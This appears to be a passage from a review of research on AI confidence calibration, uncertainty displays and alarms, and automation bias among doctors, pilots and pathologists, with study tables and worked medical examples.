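Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of miscalibration more directly in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They had 126 people, in three separate groups, identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI. Each group's AI was right 70% of the time but stated a different level of confidence.

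| AI's average stated confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy over their first answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches its accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Overstating or understating the AI's confidence by 10 points lowered people's accuracy by roughly 5 points. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. The three groups reported similar trust in their AIs.

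In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave another 126 people more help before the main task by telling them whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated and giving them feedback on practice cases. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI followed its wrong advice less often but also rejected more of its right advice. The help did not significantly improve overall results.

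One reason is that people who learned that the AI's confidence was wrong also lost trust in its answers, which were as accurate as before. When the AI was underconfident, they should have relied on it more, because it was right more often than its stated confidence implied. Participants received the warning and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the loss of trust.

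### Learning to correct a biased signal

With enough feedback, people might learn for themselves how well an AI's confidence predicts whether it is right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people over 50 trials. In each trial, an AI named a colour as the most common in a one-second animation of moving dots. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether that judgement was correct. The colours were equally common, so participants had only the AI's confidence to go by. The AI was right half the time.

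| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Shifted upwards | 55% | 87% |
| Shifted downwards | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so lower when the AI was right | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an upward or downward shift about as well as they learned the standard signal. The reversed signal was much harder to learn. Of the people who saw it, 44% were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

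Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation for *v*, the chance a person gives the AI of being right when it reports a confidence of *c*:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. At the start, *b* was about 0.6 and *w* about 0.7, so a person who saw "60%" would have thought the AI about 71% likely to be right. By the end, people with the overconfident AI had a *b* of −1.9 and a *w* of about 2.8, so they would have thought it only about 32% likely to be right when they saw "60%". People who failed to learn the reversed signal ended with a *w* close to zero, so they had come to ignore the AI's confidence.

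However, the experiment made learning unusually easy. Its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones so sharply that a perfect learner could have correctly judged whether the AI was right on 97% of the answers. Even the standard AI was not calibrated in the usual sense, since its answers at 70% confidence were right more than 99% of the time.

A realistic error would take far longer to detect. Suppose a sepsis program is right in 80% of the cases to which it assigns 90% confidence. A doctor who kept records would need about 85 confirmed cases at that level to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap, by the usual standard. If she sees two such cases a week, that would take most of a year, and the developer may have updated the program by then.

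### Does safety-critical work provide enough feedback?

Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or not at all, as is the case in much safety-critical work. An air traffic controller who turns an aircraft away after a conflict warning doesn't find out whether the two aircraft would have come too close. A pilot who leaves an area because of an icing warning may never know whether ice would have formed. A plant operator who shuts down a reactor at the first alarm may not find out whether the shutdown was necessary.

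A doctor's decision can determine what she learns. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) point out in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that people may see whether a treatment works only if the patient receives it. This makes an underconfident program harder to correct than an overconfident one. If an emergency doctor accepts an overconfident sepsis warning, she orders blood tests and may soon learn that the warning was wrong. If she dismisses a correct warning because the program gave sepsis only a 30% chance, the patient goes home, and she may never learn that he had it unless he returns to the same hospital. Her experience then seems to confirm that she can ignore such warnings.

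A hospital could collect the feedback centrally. Fifty doctors who each see two cases a week at 90% would produce 100 cases a week, more than the 85 needed above. The hospital could then correct the program's percentages, for example by temperature scaling, and no doctor would have to learn the correction from her own patients. It would still have to follow up the patients who went home, because missing outcomes would distort its correction too.

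### Why calibrated confidence can still mislead

Even perfectly calibrated percentages may not let a doctor make the best decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove this for yes-or-no decisions in which the person has a confidence of her own before seeing the AI's. They assume she is rational in a limited sense. If she would treat a patient at certain levels of her own confidence and the AI's, she would also treat when either level is higher and nothing else has changed. In symbols, her decision rule π satisfies

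π(*h*, *b*) ≤ π(*h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′,

where *h* is her confidence that the patient has the condition, *b* is the AI's, and π is 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment. The theorem states that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI is perfectly calibrated, the person's own confidence rises with the true risk, and yet every rule of this kind is worse than the best possible rule.

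An example adapted from their proof shows how this happens. Suppose a doctor and a sepsis program assess 600 patients. The program gives each patient a 30%, 40% or 70% chance of sepsis, and the doctor's own suspicion is low, medium or high. Six combinations of the two occur, with 100 patients in each, and the table shows how many patients in each combination have sepsis.

| Doctor's suspicion | Program gives 30% | Program gives 40% | Program gives 70% |
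|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 100 | – | – |
| Medium | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 | – |
| High | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The program is perfectly calibrated, since 90 of the 300 patients in its first column have sepsis, 80 of the 200 in its second and 70 of the 100 in its third. The doctor's suspicion is also informative. Sepsis occurs in 10% of the patients she suspects least, 40% of those in the middle and 50% of those she suspects most.

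In the middle column, among patients at 40%, those who worry the doctor most are the *least* likely to have sepsis. This could happen if many of them were new mothers whose readings had raised both her suspicion and the program's estimate. To decide well, she would have to give intensive care beds to the medium-suspicion patients and refuse them to the high-suspicion ones, which no doctor who is rational in the theorem's sense would do.

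At the earlier threshold of 20% for an intensive care bed, with 4 units of harm for a missed case and 1 for an unnecessary bed, the total harm depends on the information the doctor uses and how she combines it:

| How the doctor decides | Total harm for 600 patients |
|---|---|
| Follows the program's percentages alone | 360 |
| Follows her own suspicion alone | 310 |
| Uses the best rational rule that combines them | 260 |
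| Uses the best possible rule | 210 |

The program helps her, but she can't get the last 50 units of benefit without acting against what both confidence levels appear to mean.

The theorem shows that such situations exist, not that they are common, and the example is artificial. The theorem's definition of rationality is also open to challenge, because a doctor with enough feedback could notice the odd pattern in the middle column and reasonably act on it. But the reversed signal in Li and Steyvers' experiment suggests that many people would struggle to learn this pattern, even with immediate feedback and only one confidence level to consider.

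### Calibrating for the person's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose fixing this by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence. The doctor records whether her suspicion is low, medium or high. The program then shows her how often similar past patients had sepsis when a doctor's suspicion was the same. In the example, a patient with an original score of 40% would now get 10% if the doctor's suspicion is high and 70% if it is medium. The doctor can give a bed to everyone above 20%, and the total harm falls to 210.

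The remedy works because it produces what they call alignment. If the doctor's confidence and the AI's are both at least as high for one group of patients as for another, the true risk in the first group should not be lower. Perfect alignment guarantees that some rational rule is also the best possible one. When violations are no larger than *α*, some rational rule comes close to the best, with an average loss per patient of at most

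*α* × [(harm of a missed case) + 1.5 × (harm of an unnecessary treatment)].

With harms of 4 and 1, that is 5.5*α*. Reducing the largest violation to 2 percentage points would limit the loss to 0.11 units per patient.

The hospital would need enough past cases at every level of suspicion, each with both the doctor's first impression and the confirmed diagnosis. In one of the methods described, halving the tolerated error requires at least four times as many cases. The overall approach can't work where the alert comes before the doctor's first impression. One doctor's "high" may also be another's "medium", so a correction based on senior doctors' records could mislead a new colleague.

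Their first evidence came from 471 Americans in an existing dataset with four tasks, including recognising cities and detecting sarcasm. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task where the AI's confidence was best aligned with theirs. That fits the theorem, but the tasks differed in many other ways, and the researchers advised caution until someone had varied alignment within a single task.

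*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a card game in which 703 people guessed whether a card drawn from a pile of 65 would be red or black. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, made a first guess, saw a perfectly calibrated AI's estimate and then made a final guess. To reduce the alignment between one group's confidence and the AI's, the researchers chose misleading samples. These participants tended to see too few red cards when the pile had more than the AI's estimate suggested, and too many when it had fewer.

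People whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned group. But the groups also differed in which sample of cards they had seen. The theorem explains little of the gap, because the best result a rational player could achieve was almost the same in every group. People in the poorly aligned group fell further short of that result, for reasons the theorem does not cover.

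The researchers tested the remedy on a fourth group, which saw the same kind of misleading samples as the poorly aligned group, but with the AI's estimates recalibrated to players' own confidence. The recalibration used data from 302 of the 703 participants and reduced the largest violation of alignment from 20 points to 12. People then ended on the best guess about 2 percentage points more often, but the evidence for this was strong only when their first guess had already been the best one. The researchers expect more calibration data to bring a larger benefit, though such data is much harder to collect in a hospital than in a card game.

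## In what form should uncertainty be shown to an operator?

A developer with an accurate estimate of 80% still has to decide how to show it. The sepsis program could show it in at least seven forms, each of which makes a different next step easy.

| Form | What the doctor might see | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Sepsis: 80%" | Compare it with the probability at which she would treat |
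| Natural frequency | "80 of 100 patients with these readings had sepsis" | The same, and ask whether her patient resembles those 100 |
| Interval | "Between 65% and 90%" | Check whether the whole range is above her threshold |
| Ordered label | "High risk" | Decide whom to see first |
| Colour | A red light | The same, from across the room |
| Graded alarm | Silence, a warning or an alarm | Decide whether to drop what she is doing |
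| Sentence about a gap | "No blood count yet" | Get the missing information |

Labels, colours and alarms are quick to read because they leave out detail, but sometimes the doctor needs that detail. At the treatment threshold of 4.8% given earlier, a patient with a 3% probability of sepsis should go home and one with a 15% probability should get antibiotics. If the program labels everything below 20% "low", the doctor can't tell from the label which patient to treat.

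### Numbers and colours

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared two ways of showing an AI's uncertainty on a task that involved no danger. In the study, 104 people, about half of them students, matched ten customer emails to prewritten replies. An AI ranked eight possible replies to each email. One group saw a decimal score beside each reply, and the other saw a traffic-light colour. The AI's first choice was right for eight emails, and its second choice was right for the other two.

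The two emails that the AI got wrong produced opposite results:

| Scores of the top two replies | Lights | Correct with scores | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Both yellow | 66% | 88% |

In the first case, the red light may have put people off the right reply. In the second, the wrong reply had the higher score, but both replies had yellow lights, which left people to read both and choose. The outcome may have depended on where the designers set the threshold between yellow and red. But this comparison rests on one email of each kind, and the emails also differed in difficulty. People shown scores also did better on a third email, which the researchers could not explain. The two groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the work.

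Psychologists have long recommended natural frequencies because many people misread probabilities, but Markus and colleagues report inconclusive evidence that frequencies work better. They also cite criticism that earlier studies of visual displays used overly complex graphics, such as error bars.

### Why people read "likely" differently

A word such as "likely" has no fixed numerical meaning. One doctor may take it to mean 60% and another 85%, perhaps because they disagree about how common sepsis is or how much the program knows. Dreslin and Baweja cite work by Juanchich and colleagues (2017) showing that the speaker's expertise affects how people understand "I am certain". They also cite a 2025 study by Dhami and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences expressed in words than in visual displays, but interpreted every format inconsistently.

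Small changes of wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer that began with a given phrase:

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

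"Pretty sure" and "quite sure" are close in meaning, yet reliance differed by 40 percentage points between them. Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

"I'm not sure" was also chat models' most common expression of doubt. If a model uses it for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, many people will reject the answer even though it is more likely right than wrong. Printing the probability beside the phrase would at least give every reader the same figure.

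### Long answers and expressions of doubt

Language models usually give advice in prose, so users may judge its reliability by its style. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 Americans and three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers chose academic and trivia questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely, and the models answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

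People tended to overestimate how often the answers were right when they read the models' ordinary explanations. A second experiment varied the length of the explanation and the confidence expressed at its start. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

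Most participants knew little about the academic subjects, so they had few ways to judge an explanation except by how it sounded. A specialist might find an error in a long explanation that would not appear in a short one. Participants also rated answers without having to treat a patient.

Whether a model expresses doubt in the first person may also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on a language model's wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. Perhaps readers take the first phrase as a comment on the particular answer and the second as a comment on the subject in general. Either phrase would soon lose its value if the model put it before every answer.

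### One score for the answer, or many?

A language model's answer can contain a correct diagnosis and a wrong dose, and a single score for the whole answer cannot distinguish the two. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed scores help. They gave 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o mini had generated in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

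The first group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a bar with one score for the whole answer, and the third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. The fourth saw red shading on words to which the model had given a low probability.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
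| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI on about half a question more out of eight, although half of its answers were wrong. People may have agreed more because a false sentence can consist entirely of probable words, and the lack of red shading may then reassure readers. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

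More worryingly, people who saw the diagram of reasoning steps clicked a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty information. They also searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking outside sources. But the same model produced both the answer and the scores, so the scores could repeat its mistakes.

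The experiment can't establish which level of detail is best, because each level used a different method of calculating uncertainty and a different kind of picture. The researchers also deliberately left the scores uncalibrated, as they often are in practice. But the results are evidence against assuming that more detail makes users more careful.

### Telling the operator what is missing

A doctor can act on a note such as "no blood count yet" by ordering the test, whereas a lower percentage only gives her a reason to be careful.

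Two experiments come close to testing how uncertainty should be shown to an operator. Dreslin and Baweja describe a study by Schaekermann and colleagues (2020) that compared an ordinary AI assistant with one that flagged cases on which experts would probably disagree and gave arguments for the competing classifications. Experts using the second assistant reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases, and how accurately they corrected the AI's labels depended partly on how relevant its arguments were. Villavicencio and colleagues report that in the other study, by Metzger and colleagues (2024), disclaimers about a language model's limitations reduced excessive trust.

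A general disclaimer is the same for every patient, so it can't help a doctor choose which advice to check. Flagging a disputed case is more specific, but it differs from naming an input the system lacked. The argument for naming missing inputs is therefore based more on reasoning than on a direct comparison.

### Describing the problem or recommending an action

Pilots may have only seconds to respond to a warning, and a wrong response can be worse than none. Ice can stall either an aircraft's wing or its tailplane. A pilot normally recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tailplane stall by pulling back on the controls, so mistaking one for the other is dangerous.

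*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared two displays for in-flight icing. A *status display* shows where the ice is, and a *command display* recommends a response. Twenty-seven commercial pilots, nine with each display and nine with neither, each flew 20 approaches in a simulator. The ice was on the wing in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight and absent in four. The displayed information was right 70% of the time.

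Both displays helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those who had no display. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, a paper that Sarter co-wrote, give these stall rates without separating the two displays:

| Information | Stalls |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

If these rates held across all the approaches, a display that was right 70% of the time would lead to stalls in about 39% of approaches (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), compared with 30% without a display. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the rate without a display.

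Wrong information did the most damage with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. A status display shows only where the ice is, so the pilot must still choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the aircraft is not behaving as the display implies. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the system is perfectly reliable.

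Bragg and colleagues qualify this by suggesting command displays for urgent problems such as a stall, and status displays where there is more time or where a wrong action would have very severe consequences. But a stall close to the ground is urgent and a wrong response to it can be fatal, so their advice supports both types of display in that case. With nine pilots per display, the experiment is too small to show how much reliability would justify a command.

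### Alarms graded by likelihood

A plain alarm is either on or off. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, also indicates how likely the danger is. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared the two types in a simulated chemical plant with 60 participants. Participants ordered chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. In a session of 100 checks, the plain system raised 68 identical alarms. The graded system raised 16 alarms, of which 14 were correct, and 52 less reliable warnings.

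Some participants could not verify an alert. Those with plain alarms acted on about two thirds of them, while those with graded alerts acted on 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. Other participants could check a container by clicking a button. Those with plain alarms checked 92% of alerts, while those with graded alerts checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of alarms. These two groups made about equally few wrong decisions, but the group with graded alerts filled more orders correctly.

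This advantage may depend on how much effort a check takes, and checks in a real plant or hospital usually take more than a click. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* reports another experiment, in which graded alarms had no benefit when checking took more effort.

More grades are not necessarily better either. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) used the same simulated plant to compare four systems, this time without any way to check an alert:

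| System | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|
| Plain alarm, low threshold | 43% |
| Plain alarm, higher threshold | 69% |
| Three stages | Warning 29%, alarm 88% |
| Four stages | Low warning 18%, high warning 50%, alarm 88% |

The plain alarm with the higher threshold gave the best results. People who used it missed the fewest faults, even though it failed to sound for more of them, because they responded when it did go off. The four-stage system came second and clearly beat the plain alarm with the low threshold. But many of its users treated it, in effect, as a plain alarm with a higher threshold. Of the 14 users, 10 ignored most of the low warnings, and half responded to nearly all of the high ones.

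Hospitals can't apply this result directly. Faults occurred in 30% of the containers, far more often than most emergencies occur in real work, and frequent false alarms also affect professionals. Zirk and colleagues suggest that a higher threshold in medicine might only delay an alert, because a patient's condition tends to worsen over time. But a delay can be harmful in sepsis.

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) found a case in which graded alarms did harm. Students had nine seconds to search each X-ray image of a bag for weapons, with help from a system that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. At 70% and 80%, students' performance did not differ significantly between plain and graded alarms. At 90%, students with graded alarms were worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones than students with plain alarms, and worse than the system alone. Labels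 that expressed doubt may have led them to overrule good advice.

Only six students worked at each level of reliability, so this is weak evidence. Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed data from 18, but explains only one of the three exclusions. Still, the study is one of the few recent comparisons of alarm types in a security or transport setting. Comparable tests from air traffic control, driving and shipping are hard to find.

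### What time pressure and workload change

Operators need time to use uncertainty information. Markus and colleagues cite earlier research in which people had to slow down to process it. Slowing down can prevent hasty agreement with an AI, but a pilot in a stall has no time for it, and an emergency doctor who spends a minute on a diagram has a minute less for the next patient. A display that improves decisions when people work on one case at a time could therefore worsen their performance over a whole shift. The alarm experiments in the simulated plant did measure the effect on other work, because participants had a second task.

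Workload also affects whether the operator notices the display. Pilots already have a lot to look at, so another visual warning may add to the problem. Bragg and colleagues report a simulator study in which 24 pilots tested vibrations that signalled the onset, location and severity of icing, with promising results. A vibration can't convey a percentage, but it can prompt a busy pilot to check the display that shows one.

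### Choices with experimental support

Only a few design choices are supported by a comparison with an alternative, and none of these comparisons took place in a working hospital, cockpit or control room.

| Design choice | Where it helped | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the problem instead of recommending an action, if the advice is often wrong | Simulated flight in icing | Urgent problems may still call for a recommendation |
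| Use graded alarms, or a plain alarm with a higher threshold, when operators have other work | Simulated chemical plant | Faults were unusually common, and grading did harm in one X-ray test |
| Match a language model's wording to its measured confidence, and leave out length that adds nothing | Academic and trivia questions | People rated answers but had nothing at stake |
| Express doubt about a particular answer in the first person | Medical questions | The phrase is useful only if the model reserves it for doubtful answers |
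| Flag disputed cases and give the arguments on each side | Experts classifying ambiguous cases | The benefit depended on the quality of the arguments |

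## Why do trained professionals follow wrong advice or reject right advice?

Most of the experiments described so far tested members of the public, often on tasks they had never done before. Trained professionals can check an AI's advice against their own knowledge, but recent experiments show that doctors still miss many of its errors, even when they had the right answer first or had evidence in front of them that the AI was wrong.

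### Doctors who did not learn from their own patients

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 223 physicians enough evidence to discover that an AI was wrong. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. The AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

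The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

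| | Drug works equally well for both groups | Drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The labels probably misled the physicians partly by changing what they saw. In the second experiment, the average physician gave the drug to 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and to 11 of the 30 others. So she would have seen about 16 recoveries after treatment in the first group and 8 in the second, although the recovery rate was the same. If she remembered these recoveries but did not compare them with those of untreated patients, she would conclude that the drug worked, and that it worked better in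 the first group. In that experiment, physicians who gave more doses tended to rate the drug as more effective.

In the first experiment, one physician's results could not have ruled out a moderate difference between the two groups. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone could make their recovery rates differ by more than 25 percentage points. The ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse, because 60 patients were enough to show that the drug was far less effective than those ratings implied.

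The task was artificial. The physicians had no medical history to consult and did not know whether anyone had tested the AI. The experiment also does not show that they followed the labels because they came from an AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public when the labels were not described as AI-based.

Wrong advice from a person may be just as harmful as wrong advice from an AI. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which radiologists and other physicians read chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong and was labeled as coming from either an AI or a fellow radiologist. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), the label did not affect the physicians' accuracy. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency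 to follow advice.

### One set of errors, several error rates

Vinas and colleagues measured a failure to learn, which can't be expressed as an error rate. Studies that report a rate count different cases and divide by different totals, so their figures can differ enormously even when the doctors behave alike.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates on the same images with an AI's help. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a certain genetic test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert moved to the AI's side of the threshold. The move corrected an error 29 times and introduced one 38 times. The researchers divided 38 by 560 and reported an automation bias rate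 of about 7%, similar to the 6–11% that a 2012 review had found in other medical fields.

That total of 560 includes all the cases in which the AI was right, so the expert had no wrong advice to follow. If the AI had wrongly contradicted an expert's correct estimate in only 100 cases, the experts would have followed the wrong advice in 38% of them. The 38 cases may also include changes that the AI did not cause. An expert who judges a borderline image to be 24% tumour one day might say 26% two weeks later without any advice. No group repeated the task without the AI.

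A larger study of lung pathology shows how much the rate of following wrong advice depends on which diagnoses are counted. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) analysed 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right but switched to the AI's wrong answer.

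| What the researcher counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from right to wrong | All 5,264 assisted diagnoses | 0.2% |
| Changes from right to wrong | The 120 in which the AI was wrong | 10% |
| Changes from right to wrong | Those in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right (at most 39) | At least 31% |
| Final diagnoses that match the AI's error | The 120 in which the AI was wrong | 77.5% |

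A hospital needs the first rate to estimate how many patients will come to harm, and the third to judge how well its pathologists can protect patients from a faulty AI. The third rate is less certain because it depends on a small number of cases, but 0.2% would falsely reassure a hospital whose AI had started to fail more often. While the AI worked well, the pathologists changed from a wrong diagnosis to a right one 477 times and lost accuracy in only 32 cases.

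### Anchoring on the AI's number

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far the experts' estimates moved towards the AI's. A common measure is

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) ÷ (*A* − *I*),

where *I* is the person's independent estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. If a pathologist would say 20% alone, sees the AI's 40% and answers 30%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5.

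When Rosbach and colleagues fitted a similar equation to all the estimates, the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. Moving almost halfway towards the AI's estimate can be reasonable, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. The experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But with those weights, a correct estimate of 20% and an AI's wrong estimate of 40% combine to about 29%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. The experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when its advice was poor, though less than when it was good.

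Experts made half of their estimates under a 10-second countdown. The countdown raised the weight they gave the AI's advice from 0.41 to 0.48, but they gave up a correct answer 19 times with it and 19 times without it. Their error in those cases averaged 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, though with so few cases the difference is only suggestive. A countdown also differs from the pressure pathologists face in a busy laboratory.

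### Self-confidence and a long record of right advice

More experienced experts relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), those with more than 15 years in the field scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five, though only two of the 28 experts were in the less experienced group. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. This fits a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, in which people tended to follow automation when they trusted it more than themselves.

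Comparing the two kinds of confidence can go wrong if a system gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Everyone learned that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. Its accuracy in the experiment was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0%.

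Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 said afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse, and only 18 said this when the researchers asked directly about changes.

A doctor could reach this result by reasoning sensibly from the 96%. Suppose she classifies 75% of the recordings correctly by herself, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI really is 96% accurate, it will be right in about 89% of their disagreements, so she should usually give way. The picture changes as the AI gets worse:

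| AI's actual accuracy | Disagreements in 10 recordings | How often the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 75% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 5 | 25% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 0% |

From the second block on, she should usually keep her own answer. If nobody tells her the true diagnoses, her main clue is that she and the AI disagree more often, and she might blame herself for that. Schlicker and colleagues found signs that participants blamed themselves. Those who classified each recording before seeing the advice became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence fell before their trust in the AI did.

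A long record of right advice also makes checking seem pointless. The lung pathology AI was wrong about once in 44 diagnoses. A pathologist who spent two extra minutes checking each diagnosis would find about one error every hour and a half, even if she caught every one. If she has a queue of patients, she has good reason to stop checking.

### Too little time to check

Pilots often don't have even those two minutes. In the simulated icing flights described earlier, commercial pilots stalled far more often when the display was wrong than when they had no display. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that research has found automation bias in aviation, but with systems that did not use AI. Experiments that give pilots or air traffic controllers wrong advice from a modern AI are hard to find.

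### Why professionals reject correct alarms

Professionals also reject correct advice. One likely reason is that most alarms about rare conditions are false, as in the earlier sepsis example. Suppose an AI checks 10,000 brain scans, of which 1% show a bleed, and correctly classifies 90% of the scans with a bleed and 90% of those without. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, about 8%, would be true.

A radiologist also reads each scan. Suppose she is exactly as accurate as the AI, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

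| Who flags the scan | Scans with a bleed | Scans without a bleed | Share with a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Only the AI | 9 | 891 | 1% |
| Only the radiologist | 9 | 891 | 1% |
| Neither | 1 | 8,019 | 0.01% |

When the AI flags a scan that looked clear to her, the two opinions cancel out and the chance of a bleed is 1%, the same as before anyone looked. If she dismisses all these alarms, she will be right 99% of the time. But these alarms include nine of the ten bleeds she would miss alone, which are the reason for giving her a second reader. To find those nine, she would have to re-examine 900 scans, 100 for each bleed.

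Radiologists who use such a tool seem to have reached the same conclusion. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, about half agreed that they trusted the AI when it matched their own reading, but only two agreed that they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Just 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 said the extra time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits.

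These survey answers are opinions and don't show how many correct alarms the radiologists dismissed. Counts of correct alerts that staff dismissed are hard to find for any AI tool in daily use. Hospitals do have good evidence of the burden that leads staff to dismiss alerts, such as the many false ones from both versions of Epic's sepsis program.

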